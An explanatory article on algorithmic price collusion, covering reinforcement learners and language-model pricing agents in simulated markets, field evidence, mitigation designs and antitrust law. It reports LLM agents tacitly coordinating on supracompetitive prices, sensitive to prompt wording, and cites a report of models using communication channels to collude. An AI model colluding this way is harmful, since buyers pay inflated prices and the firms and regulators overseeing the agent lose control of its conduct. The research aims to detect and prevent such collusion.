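Contextual bandits learn which bid earns the most given information such as their current estimate of the item's value. With one type, LinUCB, first-price auctions brought in about a fifth less revenue than second-price auctions. Budget pacers make a fixed budget last by lowering their bids when they are spending too fast and raising them when they are spending too slowly. With two different pacing methods, the effect reversed and first-price auctions brought in more. Rawat treats the simulations as black boxes and doesn't explain the reversal.

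His null result for Q-learners averages over bidders with and without patience, memory and information about other bids, so it doesn't directly contradict the earlier experiment. But for two patient bidders that learn only from their own bids, his estimated effects add up to first-price revenue only about 0.02 below second-price revenue. The gap may be this small partly because his learners explored far more than Banchio and Skrzypacz's, starting with completely random bids. His model also includes only pairwise interactions between settings, so it could miss a combination of three or more settings that produces very low bids.

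The two studies also disagree about counterfactual learning. Based on the coding in Rawat's tables, updating the estimates for all bids lowered revenue by about 0.07 on average and by about 0.03 in first-price auctions. Telling losers the winning bid may therefore restore competition only among some kinds of learners.

Adding bidders had a more consistent effect. Going from two bidders to four raised revenue by 21% with these Q-learners and by 57% with LinUCB, and revenue also rose with both kinds of budget pacer. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auction, a third bidder made collusion harder to sustain at a discount factor of 0.99, but collusion returned at 0.999.

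### Evidence from petrol stations

Researchers using field data can't vary one setting at a time in this way. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) linked the adoption of pricing algorithms at German petrol stations to higher margins. Rawat reports that an earlier version of the study put the increase at 9% to 28%. If sellers in the standard simulated market raised their margins by that much from the competitive level, the collusion index would rise from 0 to between 0.15 and 0.45. This conversion shows only the rough scale, because real stations may not have started from competitive prices.

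Rawat notes that such studies can't isolate which feature of the software or the market raised prices. Stations might have learned to punish price cuts. They might have ignored their rivals' prices and so misjudged demand, which Conjeaud and colleagues note can raise prices without any punishment. Or the software might have become better at finding what customers would pay. Any of these could raise margins without a sudden switch in behaviour.

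Petrol markets also provide some evidence on timing. Since 2001, Western Australia has required stations to change their prices simultaneously, once a day. Conjeaud and colleagues report that most academic studies link the rule to higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany publishes station prices too but lets stations change them at any time, and researchers found that publication increased competition. The contrast fits the simulations in which simultaneous changes made collusion easier. However, the two countries' markets differ in other ways, and the Australian rule began long before learning algorithms set petrol prices.

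## Do language-model agents tip when their stated objective changes?

A firm that uses a large language model to set prices doesn't have to write a reward function. It states an objective in a prompt, such as maximizing long-run profit, and the model replies with a price. This objective partly replaces the reward function that a Q-learner would use, and the model's prices also depend on tendencies it acquired in earlier training. Profit is still the payoff, and the agent receives the figure after every round, but unlike in Q-learning, no formula uses it to update a value estimate.

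Most of these agents don't update their weights, the numbers set in training, while they play. They learn only from the text in each round's prompt, which contains a table of recent prices and profits and the notes that the model wrote for itself in the previous round. They have no learning rate α or exploration rate ε to adjust, but identical set-ups can still produce different runs because the model chooses its words partly at random. Language-model agents often settle on a price within a few hundred rounds, while the Q-learners in the standard market trained for a million.

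### Two openings for the same prompt

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in the standard pricing market, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. The agents didn't know the demand formula, or that their rival was a program, and they could signal to each other only through prices. Every prompt made long-run profit the top priority, but the researchers tried two openings:

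- The profit opening told the agent to explore different strategies but avoid actions "which undermine profitability".
- The undercutting opening suggested risky or aggressive experiments and added that charging less than the competitor usually sells more.

Each opening had 21 runs of 300 rounds. Over the last 50 rounds, agents with the undercutting opening charged 1.69 on average, and their average profit corresponds to a collusion index of about 0.55. Agents with the profit opening charged significantly more, sometimes more than the monopoly price, and their profits came close to the monopoly level. Prices stayed above the competitive level with both openings, but how far above depended on a few words about how to pursue the objective.

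When the researchers asked agents with the profit opening whether a lower price would sell more, they consistently said yes, so the undercutting opening gave the agents no new information. Its extra words seem to have changed which considerations the agents acted on. To test this, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an early round, deleted one agent's notes and inserted a plan from another run. A plan to avoid a price war raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, and a plan to undercut lowered it by 0.038. Deleting the notes could also have affected prices, but it can't explain why the two plans moved them in opposite directions.

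The agents responded only mildly to price cuts. With the profit opening, a cut of 10 cents by one seller was followed by a cut of about 1 cent by its rival in the next round. If the first seller kept its price down, the estimates imply that the rival would eventually drop by about 2 cents. Fish and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent with reward and punishment, but the response is too weak to make undercutting unprofitable. Two sellers at 1.80 earn 0.327 each. If one cuts to 1.70 permanently and the other drifts down to 1.78, the first earns 0.345. A regression on everyday price movements may understate the response to a sudden large cut. Still, the agents' efforts to avoid a price war may have done more to keep prices high than actual retaliation would have.

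GPT-5.2 also set high prices, averaging 1.79 when the researchers repeated the test with the profit opening in February 2026. With GPT-4, prices stayed above the competitive level even when demand varied at random or one seller had the better product.

### Telling the agents how patient to be

Both openings set long-run profit as the goal. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the objective. They prompted each agent to maximise discounted profit, with a stated discount factor of 0.95 for a patient seller and 0 for a short-sighted one. The market was otherwise the same. The main experiments used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, with ten runs for each combination.

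Two patient sellers charged 1.80 on average, 22% above the competitive price. Two short-sighted sellers charged 1.47, almost exactly the competitive price. A pair with one of each charged 1.62, 10% above the competitive price.

When one seller is patient and the other is short-sighted, prices are higher than the researchers' theory allows. In their model, a price above the competitive level of 1.47 lasts only if both sellers are patient enough, and a short-sighted seller (δ = 0) never is. But the price that earns a short-sighted seller the most in a single round rises with its rival's price, so it has no reason to charge 1.47 when its rival charges more. In one typical run, the patient seller settled at about 1.65 and the short-sighted one at about 1.60. Against a rival at 1.65, the best single-round price is about 1.55, and 1.60 earns only 1% less.

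At those prices, the patient seller earns 0.263 a round and the short-sighted one earns 0.297. Each would earn 0.223 under competition, so the short-sighted seller gains almost twice as much. The patient seller would have earned about 0.327 with another patient seller.

These experiments show a large effect, but the only reported discount factors (δ) are 0 and 0.95, so the results don't locate a point where the agents' behavior switches. Grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price in this market from about δ = 0.39, and testing whether the agents' behavior changes at that threshold would require several values on either side of it. Each run also ended once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, so any later collapse would have been missed.

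### A more sensitive model

Keppo and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5-mini, a smaller commercial model from OpenAI, running each combination five times. They then added an instruction to avoid collusion that didn't say how. The table gives average prices.

| Sellers | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini, told not to collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 2.31 | 1.04 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 2.00 | 1.05 |
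| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| One can't see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 2.09 | 1.44 |

Changing the stated discount factor moved GPT-5-mini's price from 2.31 to 1.05, nearly four times as far as it moved DeepSeek-R1's. Neither of GPT-5-mini's prices makes much sense for a seller that wants profit. At 2.31, buyers pay 57% more than under competition, but each seller earns only about 7% more because so many customers buy nothing.

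At a price of 1.05, with a unit cost of 1, each seller earns about 0.025. A seller interested only in the current round would raise its price to about 1.33 and earn roughly 0.08, three times as much. The short-sighted agents were therefore not maximising immediate profit. They may have taken a discount factor of zero as a reason to undercut regardless of profit.

The instruction not to collude had a similar effect. It lowered two patient sellers' prices from 2.31 to 1.04, well below the competitive price. It barely changed two short-sighted sellers' prices because they were already near cost. When one seller couldn't see its rival's past prices, the instruction lowered the average price only to 1.44, close to the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues caution that firms may have little reason to add such an instruction and that regulators may be unable to check whether they have.

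### Why wording matters in one study and not in another

Fish and colleagues also tried to make their agents less patient. They replaced the undercutting opening's long-run objective with one that still covered many periods but in which earlier profit was always better than later profit. The average price over 12 runs was 1.685, compared with 1.689 before. In the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, changing the sellers' patience removed the whole 22% rise.

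Much of the difference may come from how strong the two instructions were. A seller told to prefer earlier profit could have any discount factor below one, including 0.99, at which collusion is easy to sustain in theory. A seller with a discount factor of zero ignores the future. An agent that understood both instructions perfectly could therefore reasonably leave its price unchanged after the mild one and change it completely after the strong one.

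The milder wording also led agents to write about price wars 1.7 times as often as the original undercutting opening did. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the agents attend to it more. If so, the sentence pushed prices in opposite directions, and the effects could have cancelled out.

The studies also used different models, GPT-4 in one and DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-mini in the other. Even the last two responded very differently to the same numbers. Nobody has tested one model with both the mild and the strong instruction in otherwise identical prompts, which would separate the effect of the wording from that of the model.

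A sentence in the prompt can also change an agent's behavior a great deal without changing its stated objective, as the two openings did. A remark about undercutting would not affect a Q-learner unless someone built it into the reward or the starting estimates. A language model gets its objective in the same prompt as everything else, so any sentence there can change how it weighs the others.

Each agent in all these experiments kept the same objective throughout, so the experiments can't show whether withdrawing an instruction undoes its effect. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied language-model agents in a joint task, not a market, and found that collusion often outlasted the reward that had caused it, a form of hysteresis.

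### From two sellers to five

Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of patient DeepSeek-R1 sellers. They compared every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. The table adds the competitive price for each number of sellers, calculated from the same demand formula.

| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 | Competitive price for that number | Above that price |
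|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

Measured against the right benchmark, four sellers raised prices by about as much as two did. With five sellers, the lowest price in the final round was still 15% above the competitive price after 1,000 rounds, and the five prices never came close enough together to meet the researchers' test for convergence. The fifth seller therefore weakened collusion but didn't restore competition in that time.

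The sharpest change came between three sellers and four, where the average price fell from 2.00 to 1.63. Three sellers maximize their joint profit at exactly 2.00, so these agents found the monopoly price. Agents that cannot talk may find a round number like 2.00 easier to agree on, which could explain some of the three sellers' success. Coordination also took longer as the market grew, averaging 195 rounds for two sellers, 208 for three and 542 for four.

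### Preferences set in training

A developer can change an agent's preferences before anyone writes a prompt. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a small set of worked solutions to economic games, including a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. One version learned to maximise its own payoff, while the other learned to balance its own payoff against what would happen if everyone acted the same way, a question associated with the philosopher Immanuel Kant.

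In a simple version of the moral rule, an agent gives weight k to what it would earn if its partner copied its action, and 1−k to what it actually earns. In the running example with R = 40, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 40 for any k. Defecting against a cooperator is worth 50(1−k) + 25k, because both would earn 25 if the partner copied the defection. Cooperating is therefore better when k exceeds 0.4. At R = 48, this threshold falls to 0.08.

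Lu and colleagues then let both versions and the original model set prices in a repeated market with two sellers. They used one prompt that implicitly encouraged collusion and another that emphasised competition.

| Agent | Prompt that encourages collusion | Prompt that emphasises competition |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | close to the monopoly price | slightly above competitive |
| Self-interested | moderately above competitive | competitive |
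| Moral | above competitive, but the lowest of the three | well below competitive |

Changing the prompt moved the original model's prices the most and the moral version's the least. Training therefore affected both the price level and how much the prompt's wording could shift it. A firm that fine-tunes its pricing model may be able to make it less sensitive to accidental changes in the prompt.

The moral agent charged less than the others under both prompts, which is surprising given the rule. If both sellers must charge the same price, each earns the most at the monopoly price, so a rule that favours cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma should favour collusion here. The agent may have learned a broader idea of right conduct that includes the buyers, who have no counterpart in the two-player games it trained on. Lu and colleagues suggest that moral preferences could make pricing more competitive,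 but that seems to depend on the model giving weight to the buyers' losses, which the formula doesn't require.

### What the agent can see and say

Agents with similar instructions can behave differently if they receive different information. Hiding the rival's past prices from one seller cut the price rise for DeepSeek-R1 from 22% to 7%. In a typical run, the seller with less information stayed at 1.60 and did not respond to its rival's attempts to raise prices, so the rival settled at 1.55 to take some of its customers.

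Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested this in a harsher market, where the products are identical and the cheapest seller takes every customer. The competitive price there is close to cost, and most standard learning algorithms end up near it. The researchers compared two ways of using a language model:

- In one set-up, the agent saw the raw history, including its rival's prices, and chose one price every round.
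- In the other, the agent saw a summary of its past results and, every 25 rounds, chose a set of probabilities from which the software drew its prices.

Two agents given the raw history kept prices well above cost, while two given summaries moved towards the competitive level. In the raw history, a rival's steady high price is easy to notice and match. A summary of profits mostly shows which prices have been profitable, and after a failed attempt at a high price the agent shifted its probabilities towards lower prices. The two set-ups differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters most. But a regulator that checked only the prompt and the model could miss the cause of a high price.

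Most pricing experiments also prevent the sellers from communicating. Fish and colleagues point to a 2026 report by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, in which language models had ways to communicate and used them to collude. They take it as a sign that collusion in real markets could be stronger than in their experiments. A single report shows that such agreements can happen, but it doesn't establish how often they would.

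### Who profits in a mixed market

Competing firms may well buy their pricing software from different companies. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) placed four sellers in one market and varied which model ran each one. The models were inexpensive versions of Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek. All received the same instruction to maximise cumulative profit over the long run. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

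| Sellers | Average price | Collusion index | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

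With the same objective in the same market, profits ranged from near-monopoly to below competitive levels. The GPT sellers' index was negative because in most runs their prices drifted far above the monopoly level and drove customers away, not because they competed.

The results depended heavily on each model's opening price. In every run, Gemini sellers started at 3.00 and Claude sellers at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which these two models rarely changed them. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price settled at the opening price of 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that nobody had a reason to leave, but a single seller that cut its price to about 1.80 would have earned roughly 16 times as much in that round.

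A starting price can therefore matter as much for these agents as starting estimates do for Q-learners. An agent that has written itself notes to hold its price may never look for a better one, while a Q-learner that keeps exploring may eventually find one by accident.

When models shared a market, the one that kept prices high usually earned less than the one that priced slightly lower. With two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. At exactly those prices, a Gemini seller would earn 0.167 a round and a DeepSeek seller 0.197. DeepSeek earned more in 14 of the 20 runs, Gemini earned more in one, and the other five were ties.

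The six-cent gap lasted because Gemini, after round 30, lowered its price only 22% of the time when a rival newly undercut it. If it had matched DeepSeek at 1.79 and nothing else had changed, it would have earned 0.178. But matching might have set off further cuts, so keeping its higher price wasn't necessarily a mistake. Both models earned about twice the competitive profit of 0.08. The arrangement resembles extortion in the prisoner's dilemma, where the player that gives way gets the smaller share but still does better than under mutual defection. But Lee found no sign that this arrangement required planning. It follows from the models' different opening prices and readiness to cut.

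Fish and colleagues saw the same pattern with a single model. When one GPT-4 agent had the profit opening and the other had the undercutting opening, the agent with the profit opening charged more and earned less. It also charged less than it did against a copy of itself, so its partner's prompt affected its behaviour too. A firm could therefore gain from a more aggressive instruction if its rival kept a cautious one, much as a learner in the shared-pool game could gain by exploring more than its partner.

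The model that leads prices up doesn't always lose. When Keppo and colleagues paired their 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version, prices still averaged 21% above the competitive level. In one run, the larger model led the market up by holding a steady price until the smaller one followed. It then took the more profitable position by moving to 1.75 while the smaller model stayed near 1.80.

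Studies have not settled whether mixing different agents makes a market more competitive. Pairing the DeepSeek-R1 agent with a Q-learner prevented stable collusion in all 20 of Keppo and colleagues' runs, although prices ended 8% above the competitive level when the Q-learner was still learning. In Lee's experiment, the average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding Gemini seemed to raise collusion and adding Claude without Gemini seemed to lower it, but no individual combination had a statistically significant effect after the main correction for multiple comparisons.

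The evidence on which models earn more is firmer. In all six pairings, one model earned significantly more than the other, and the results gave a consistent order, with DeepSeek first, then Claude, Gemini and GPT. With one seller of each model, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek, so even this order depends on which other models are selling. Lee expects the ranking to change as new versions replace these.

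## How can market incentives be set so that a small error does not flip the outcome?

Before setting incentives, a designer has to decide which outcome to protect. Agents that draw on a common resource, such as the apple pickers in the Harvest game, should cooperate, while sellers should compete. An intervention that helps in one setting can do harm in the other. For example, a rule against retaliation would help buyers by making price cuts safer for sellers, but in Harvest the same rule would prohibit the fines that kept the apples growing.

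### A worked safety margin

Suppose the two shops in the running example face R = 48 and δ = 0.75, and their programs hardly explore. Meylahn and Schäfer's boundary for memory-one learners predicts lasting high prices when δ exceeds (T+P−R−S)/(R−P). At R = 48, this is 15/23, or about 0.65, so the prediction is collusion. Solving for R gives the payoff at which the prediction reverses:

$$R=\frac{T+P-S+\delta P}{1+\delta}=\frac{63+18.75}{1.75}\approx 46.7$$

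A regulator could charge each shop 1.5 points whenever both set the high price. That would lower R to 46.5, and the formula would predict competition. The charge has to apply only when both shops set the high price. A 3% tax on all profits would not change the prediction, because it shrinks the top and bottom of the fraction in the same proportion.

At R = 46.5, the margin is only 0.2 points. The boundary for δ is then 16.5/21.5, or 0.767, so if the shops' true discount factor is 0.77 instead of 0.75, the formula again predicts collusion. The table shows the value of R above which the formula predicts collusion.

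| δ | ε near 0 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 47.4 | 48.4 | 49.5 |
| 0.75 | 46.7 | 47.8 | 48.9 |
| 0.80 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 48.4 |
| 0.90 | 45.0 | 46.2 | 47.3 |

Misjudging how much the programs explore matters just as much. A regulator that believes they explore at a rate of 5% would consider R = 47.5 safe at δ = 0.75. But if exploration has almost stopped, the formula predicts collusion at that payoff.

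If the regulator knows only that δ lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and ε between 0 and 0.1, it has to lower R below 45 to be on the competitive side in every case. That takes a charge of more than 3 points, twice the original charge. A designer who wants cooperation under the same uncertainty needs R above 49.5, within half a point of T.

These margins allow for errors in δ and ε but not for errors in the formula. At R = 48 and δ = 0.75, Kasberger and colleagues' programs cooperated in at most 31% of their choices, although the formula predicts that cooperation dominates. Cooperation also probably declines gradually near the boundary, so some collusion could survive just below it. No comparable formula exists for markets with many prices, where designers have mostly tried to change which seller gets the customers.

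### Showing buyers the cheaper seller

Online marketplaces already decide which sellers a buyer sees, so they can reward sellers for cutting prices. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies a rule called price-directed prominence, which shows buyers only the sellers with the lowest prices. If there are two sellers and the platform displays one, the cheaper seller gets every customer. If they tie, the platform picks one at random.

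Whether this helps buyers depends on whether the sellers keep colluding. The table applies the rule to the standard two-seller market, using the same demand formula as before. Consumer surplus is what buyers gain from the market after paying, and it is zero if no seller is on display.

| | Both sellers on display | Only the cheaper seller |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers compete | price 1.47, surplus 0.72 | price 1.00, surplus 1.00 |
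| Sellers collude fully | price 1.92, surplus 0.33 | price 1.80, surplus 0.29 |

Competing sellers cut their prices to cost, because a seller charging more would lose all its customers to a slightly cheaper rival. Colluding sellers also charge less than before, but buyers lose more from the missing product than they gain from the lower price.

The rule makes collusion only a little harder to sustain. Under it, two colluding sellers each get half the monopoly profit on average. A seller that slightly undercuts the other gets all of it for one round and then nothing, because competition drives the price down to cost. Colluding is worthwhile if half the profit in every round is worth at least the whole profit once, which requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.5. Without the rule, sustaining the monopoly price requires a δ of at least about 0.39. Most of the learners in the simulated pricing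 markets had a δ of 0.95, far above both thresholds.

Dynamic price-directed prominence goes further by protecting a seller that cuts its price. The seller keeps its prominent place in later rounds as long as it doesn't raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a set amount. This makes it harder for rivals to punish the cut. In theory, even sellers that are almost infinitely patient then can't sustain collusion.

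An earlier version of the article, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020), reports simulations of both rules with Q-learning sellers. The simple rule lowered prices, but not always by enough to make up for the lost variety. Buyers' surplus sometimes rose by more than 35% under the simple rule and by more than 75% under the dynamic rule. The 2023 article concludes that large gains may require a platform to use sellers' past behaviour and treat them unequally. Doing so stops the algorithms from taking turns at attracting buyers and splitting the profits.

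Favouring the cheapest seller may also keep prices from settling. In the model in *Price Stability and Improved Buyer Utility with Presentation Design* (2025), two sellers under such a rule have no pair of fixed prices that both would want to keep. Johnson and colleagues' model has a stable pair, with both prices at cost, so the effect depends on the details of the market.

*Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) points out that a monopoly platform taking a commission on sales has a direct incentive to keep prices high. But Johnson and colleagues found that rules that help buyers can also raise the platform's profit, depending on how it earns its revenue.

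Ranking can also weaken competition unintentionally. In simulations described by Carnegie Mellon University, personalised rankings led to higher prices than rankings that were the same for every buyer. When a platform ranks products by each buyer's tastes, a price cut does less to improve a seller's position, so the seller has less reason to make one.

### Letting the platform learn its own rule

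Hiding all but one seller leaves buyers with less variety. In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022) instead have the platform display every seller whose price is at or below a threshold. They prove that a threshold just above cost brings consumer surplus close to its maximum, with all sellers displayed.

In the experiments, the platform is also a learner, and its reward is consumer surplus. It sets a rule, lets two Q-learning sellers adapt for 50,000 rounds, and then collects its reward over 30 more. Over ten runs, this brought consumer surplus close to its maximum of about 0.94. Both sellers stayed on display and charged about 1.24, the lowest of the five available prices that was above cost. When the platform instead collected its reward in every round, while the sellers were still adapting, it did no better than dynamic prominence.

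The platform doesn't need to see inside the sellers' software, because it learned equally good rules when it could observe only their prices. It also succeeded when its reward was a simple combination of low prices and the number of sellers on display, so it doesn't need an exact formula for consumer surplus.

However, a fixed threshold lets a small error change the outcome in a new way. Suppose the threshold allows a price of 1.24 but not the next available price, about 1.53. If the sellers' cost rises from 1.20 to 1.25, they can no longer make a profit at 1.24, and the platform hides them if they charge 1.53. When Brero and colleagues raised the cost from 1 to 1.38 or 1.67, consumer surplus under the fixed threshold fell to zero.

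A threshold that varied with current prices could work better, but only after a change in training. Brero and colleagues had the sellers charge random prices in 40% of the rounds in which the platform collected its reward. The platform then learned to display higher-priced sellers when costs were higher, while still preventing most collusion at the original cost. The same training didn't make the fixed threshold effective, because no single value worked at every cost.

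### Taking the profit out of retaliation

Platform rules require a platform. A proposal from September 2026 changes the sellers' own reward functions instead. In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) train each seller on

$$\text{profit}-\lambda D$$

where D measures how differently the seller behaves after its rival has cut its price. For each available price, one takes the probability of charging it after a cut and the probability of charging it otherwise. D is half the sum of the absolute differences.

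For example, a seller might charge a high price 90% of the time after its rival has kept its price up, but only 20% of the time after the rival has cut it, and charge a single low price otherwise. The probability of each price then differs by 0.7 between the two cases, so D = ½(0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7. With monopoly profit scaled to 1, a weight of λ = 0.2 costs this seller 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, or 14% of monopoly profit, every round.

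A seller can avoid the penalty by always charging the monopoly price, whatever its rival does. The method therefore also uses belief injection. Every 100 rounds, it updates each seller's estimates with five invented experiences in which the seller undercuts its rival and suffers no retaliation. This raises the seller's estimate of what undercutting earns.

Sivachandran and Paleja tested the method, which they call CURB, in the standard market with 15 prices and ran each condition 20 times. They also trained sellers under the two prominence rules and then tested them without the rules.

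| Training | First seller's price | Second seller's price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.81 | 1.82 | 0.88 |
| Price-directed prominence | 1.45 | 1.72 | 0.07 |
| Dynamic prominence | 1.52 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| CURB, λ = 0.2 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.003 |

The effect depended sharply on the penalty weight λ. With two sellers, a weight of 0.05 made little difference, 0.1 partly reduced collusion, and 0.2 almost eliminated it. With three sellers, 0.2 was only partly effective, and only a weight of 0.5 brought the index close to zero. A penalty tuned for two sellers can therefore be too weak after a third enters, even though a third seller usually makes collusion harder.

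Both parts of the method were necessary. At λ = 0.2, the penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and belief injection alone hardly reduced it. The method also worked for sellers with neural networks and in a market where firms choose quantities.

The case for CURB rests mainly on these simulation results, because the paper's proof gives less assurance. The proof requires λ to exceed the range of possible profits, which is about 1 on this scale, but the largest λ in the experiments was 0.5. It also assumes that a learner compares whole strategies, including the penalty each would incur. A Q-learner compares single actions, and the penalty in any one round is almost the same whichever price it picks.

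To use CURB, a designer must observe rivals' prices, define what counts as a price cut and have access to each seller's learning rule. Sivachandran and Paleja counted any price below the recent median as a cut. They suggest designers could choose the definition so that the penalty falls only on coordination that harms third parties. That might spare the fines in Harvest, but the designer would need to know in advance which patterns are harmful.

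The method targets collusion that depends on punishment, so it may do little about high prices that persist because sellers explored too little. Sellers also have no obvious reason to adopt it. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* notes that independent software providers can gain by steering their clients away from price wars, because more profitable clients keep their subscriptions.

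### Changing what language-model sellers earn

Most language-model sellers don't update their weights from rewards, so CURB can't be applied to them directly. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, September 2026) instead tests changes to the prompt, the profits sellers see and the market itself. It uses DeepSeek-V3.1 in Fish and colleagues' set-up, with their prompt openings about profit and undercutting.

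The prompt change was a warning that an antitrust regulator monitors the market and may penalise sustained high prices. The change to profits imitated the damages that a cartel might have to pay, without telling the sellers how the calculation worked. It had three steps:

1. The regulator places the average price on a scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly) and averages this over 25 rounds. The probability of detection starts at 2% and rises once the average passes 0.2. Sudden price increases raise it further.
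2. Each seller builds up damages based on its overcharge per unit and the number of units it sells. Old damages fade by 10% a round.
3. The regulator multiplies the damages by the probability of detection and subtracts the result from the seller's profit.

The table shows what each seller would earn in the long run if both held the same price, calculated from Garra's formulas.

| Price | Profit before damages | Profit after damages |
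|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.65 | 28.9 | 26.9 |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 33.7 | 17.4 |

Damages make monopoly pricing less profitable than competition, but they don't remove the gain from a moderate overcharge. Two sellers that coordinated on a price of 1.65 would still earn a fifth more than they would by competing.

To change the market, Garra added a seller that picked a random price between about 1.43 and 1.52 each round. This lowered the competitive price for the other two sellers from 1.47 to 1.39. The next table gives average prices over the last 50 of 300 rounds.

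| Intervention | Profit opening | Undercutting opening | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.33 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 0.13 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 1.43 | 0.08 |
| Random entrant | 1.33 | 1.29 | 0.04 |

With the profit opening, the warning removed more than half the overcharge and the damages removed most of it. All three interventions also made prices less sensitive to the wording of the objective, so a careless phrase would do less harm. The difference between the openings was no longer statistically significant under any intervention, but with only seven runs per combination, this doesn't show that the difference had disappeared.

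The entrant had the largest effect, partly because a third seller adds ordinary competition. Prices fell below even the new competitive level, which Garra cautions may not be the right target for a regulator. Someone would also have to run a real business that sets prices this way.

Expected damages require less intervention in the market but more information. The regulator has to see prices and quantities and know the competitive and monopoly prices, which depend on costs and demand. If the sellers' cost rose from 1 to 1.10, the competitive price would rise to about 1.56, just inside the tolerance of 0.2. If it rose to 1.20, the competitive price would be about 1.65, and a regulator that hadn't updated its figures would assign a 17% probability of detection to sellers that were competing normally.

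### Testing an objective before using it

Anyone who writes an objective for a market agent should test each reward weight and setting over a range of values, not just at the intended one. CURB would have seemed to fail if tested only at λ = 0.05, and to solve the problem if tested only at 0.2. Designers should also test settings in combination, since the payoff needed for a safe outcome in the running example depends on both δ and ε. For a language model, the prompt's wording is one of these settings. Without any intervention, Garra's two openings led to prices 33 cents apart.

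The agent should also be tested against opponents unlike itself. In the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, pairing a patient agent with a Q-learner that had stopped learning left prices only 2% above the competitive level. But the agent colluded with a smaller version of the same model about as well as with a copy of itself, so testing against a single different opponent isn't enough. Tests against copies are still necessary because competitors may buy the same software. Keppo and colleagues note that in German petrol markets, algorithmic pricing raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted it.

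Averages can hide one-sided losses. Sellers trained under price-directed prominence had an average collusion index of only 0.07, but one charged 1.45 and the other 1.72. At exactly those prices, the cheaper seller would earn 0.309 a round and the other 0.167. A designer who checked only the index would miss that one client was earning almost twice as much as the other. Reporting each agent's profit separately in every run would reveal the difference.

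Finally, a designer should undo each change and check whether behaviour returns. In Yang and colleagues' coordination game, a temporary rise in one player's temperature permanently moved the pair to a different outcome. In Sivachandran and Paleja's test, sellers trained under the prominence rules stayed close to competitive profits after the rules were removed, but the test doesn't show whether a remedy can break up existing collusion. Other studies don't show this either, because CURB was active from the start of training, Garra's interventions were active from the start of each run, and Brero and colleagues' sellers began exploring afresh whenever the platform changed its rule. A firm that discovers collusion in software already in use would need a test that starts from the high prices.

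### What competition law reaches

Cartel law in the United States and the European Union has traditionally required some form of agreement or coordination between firms. Programs that separately learn to keep prices high do not clearly meet this requirement. In 2022, Brero and colleagues repeated an earlier assessment by Calvano and colleagues that such collusion is unlikely to break antitrust law, because the programs respond to profits and have made no explicit agreement.

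Authorities have more to act on when firms share software. Sivachandran and Paleja recount that the US Department of Justice sued the software company RealPage in August 2024, claiming that landlords using the company's pricing program had raised rents in step. Keppo and colleagues say the case targets information sharing. Their experiments partly support that approach, because prices rose much less when one seller couldn't see its rival's past prices. But the case doesn't settle how the law treats two firms whose separate programs learn only from public prices.

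Keppo and colleagues also suggest that merger reviews should consider whether a deal would give previously different sellers the same pricing objectives. Regulators could then act before any collusion occurred, without having to prove an agreement.

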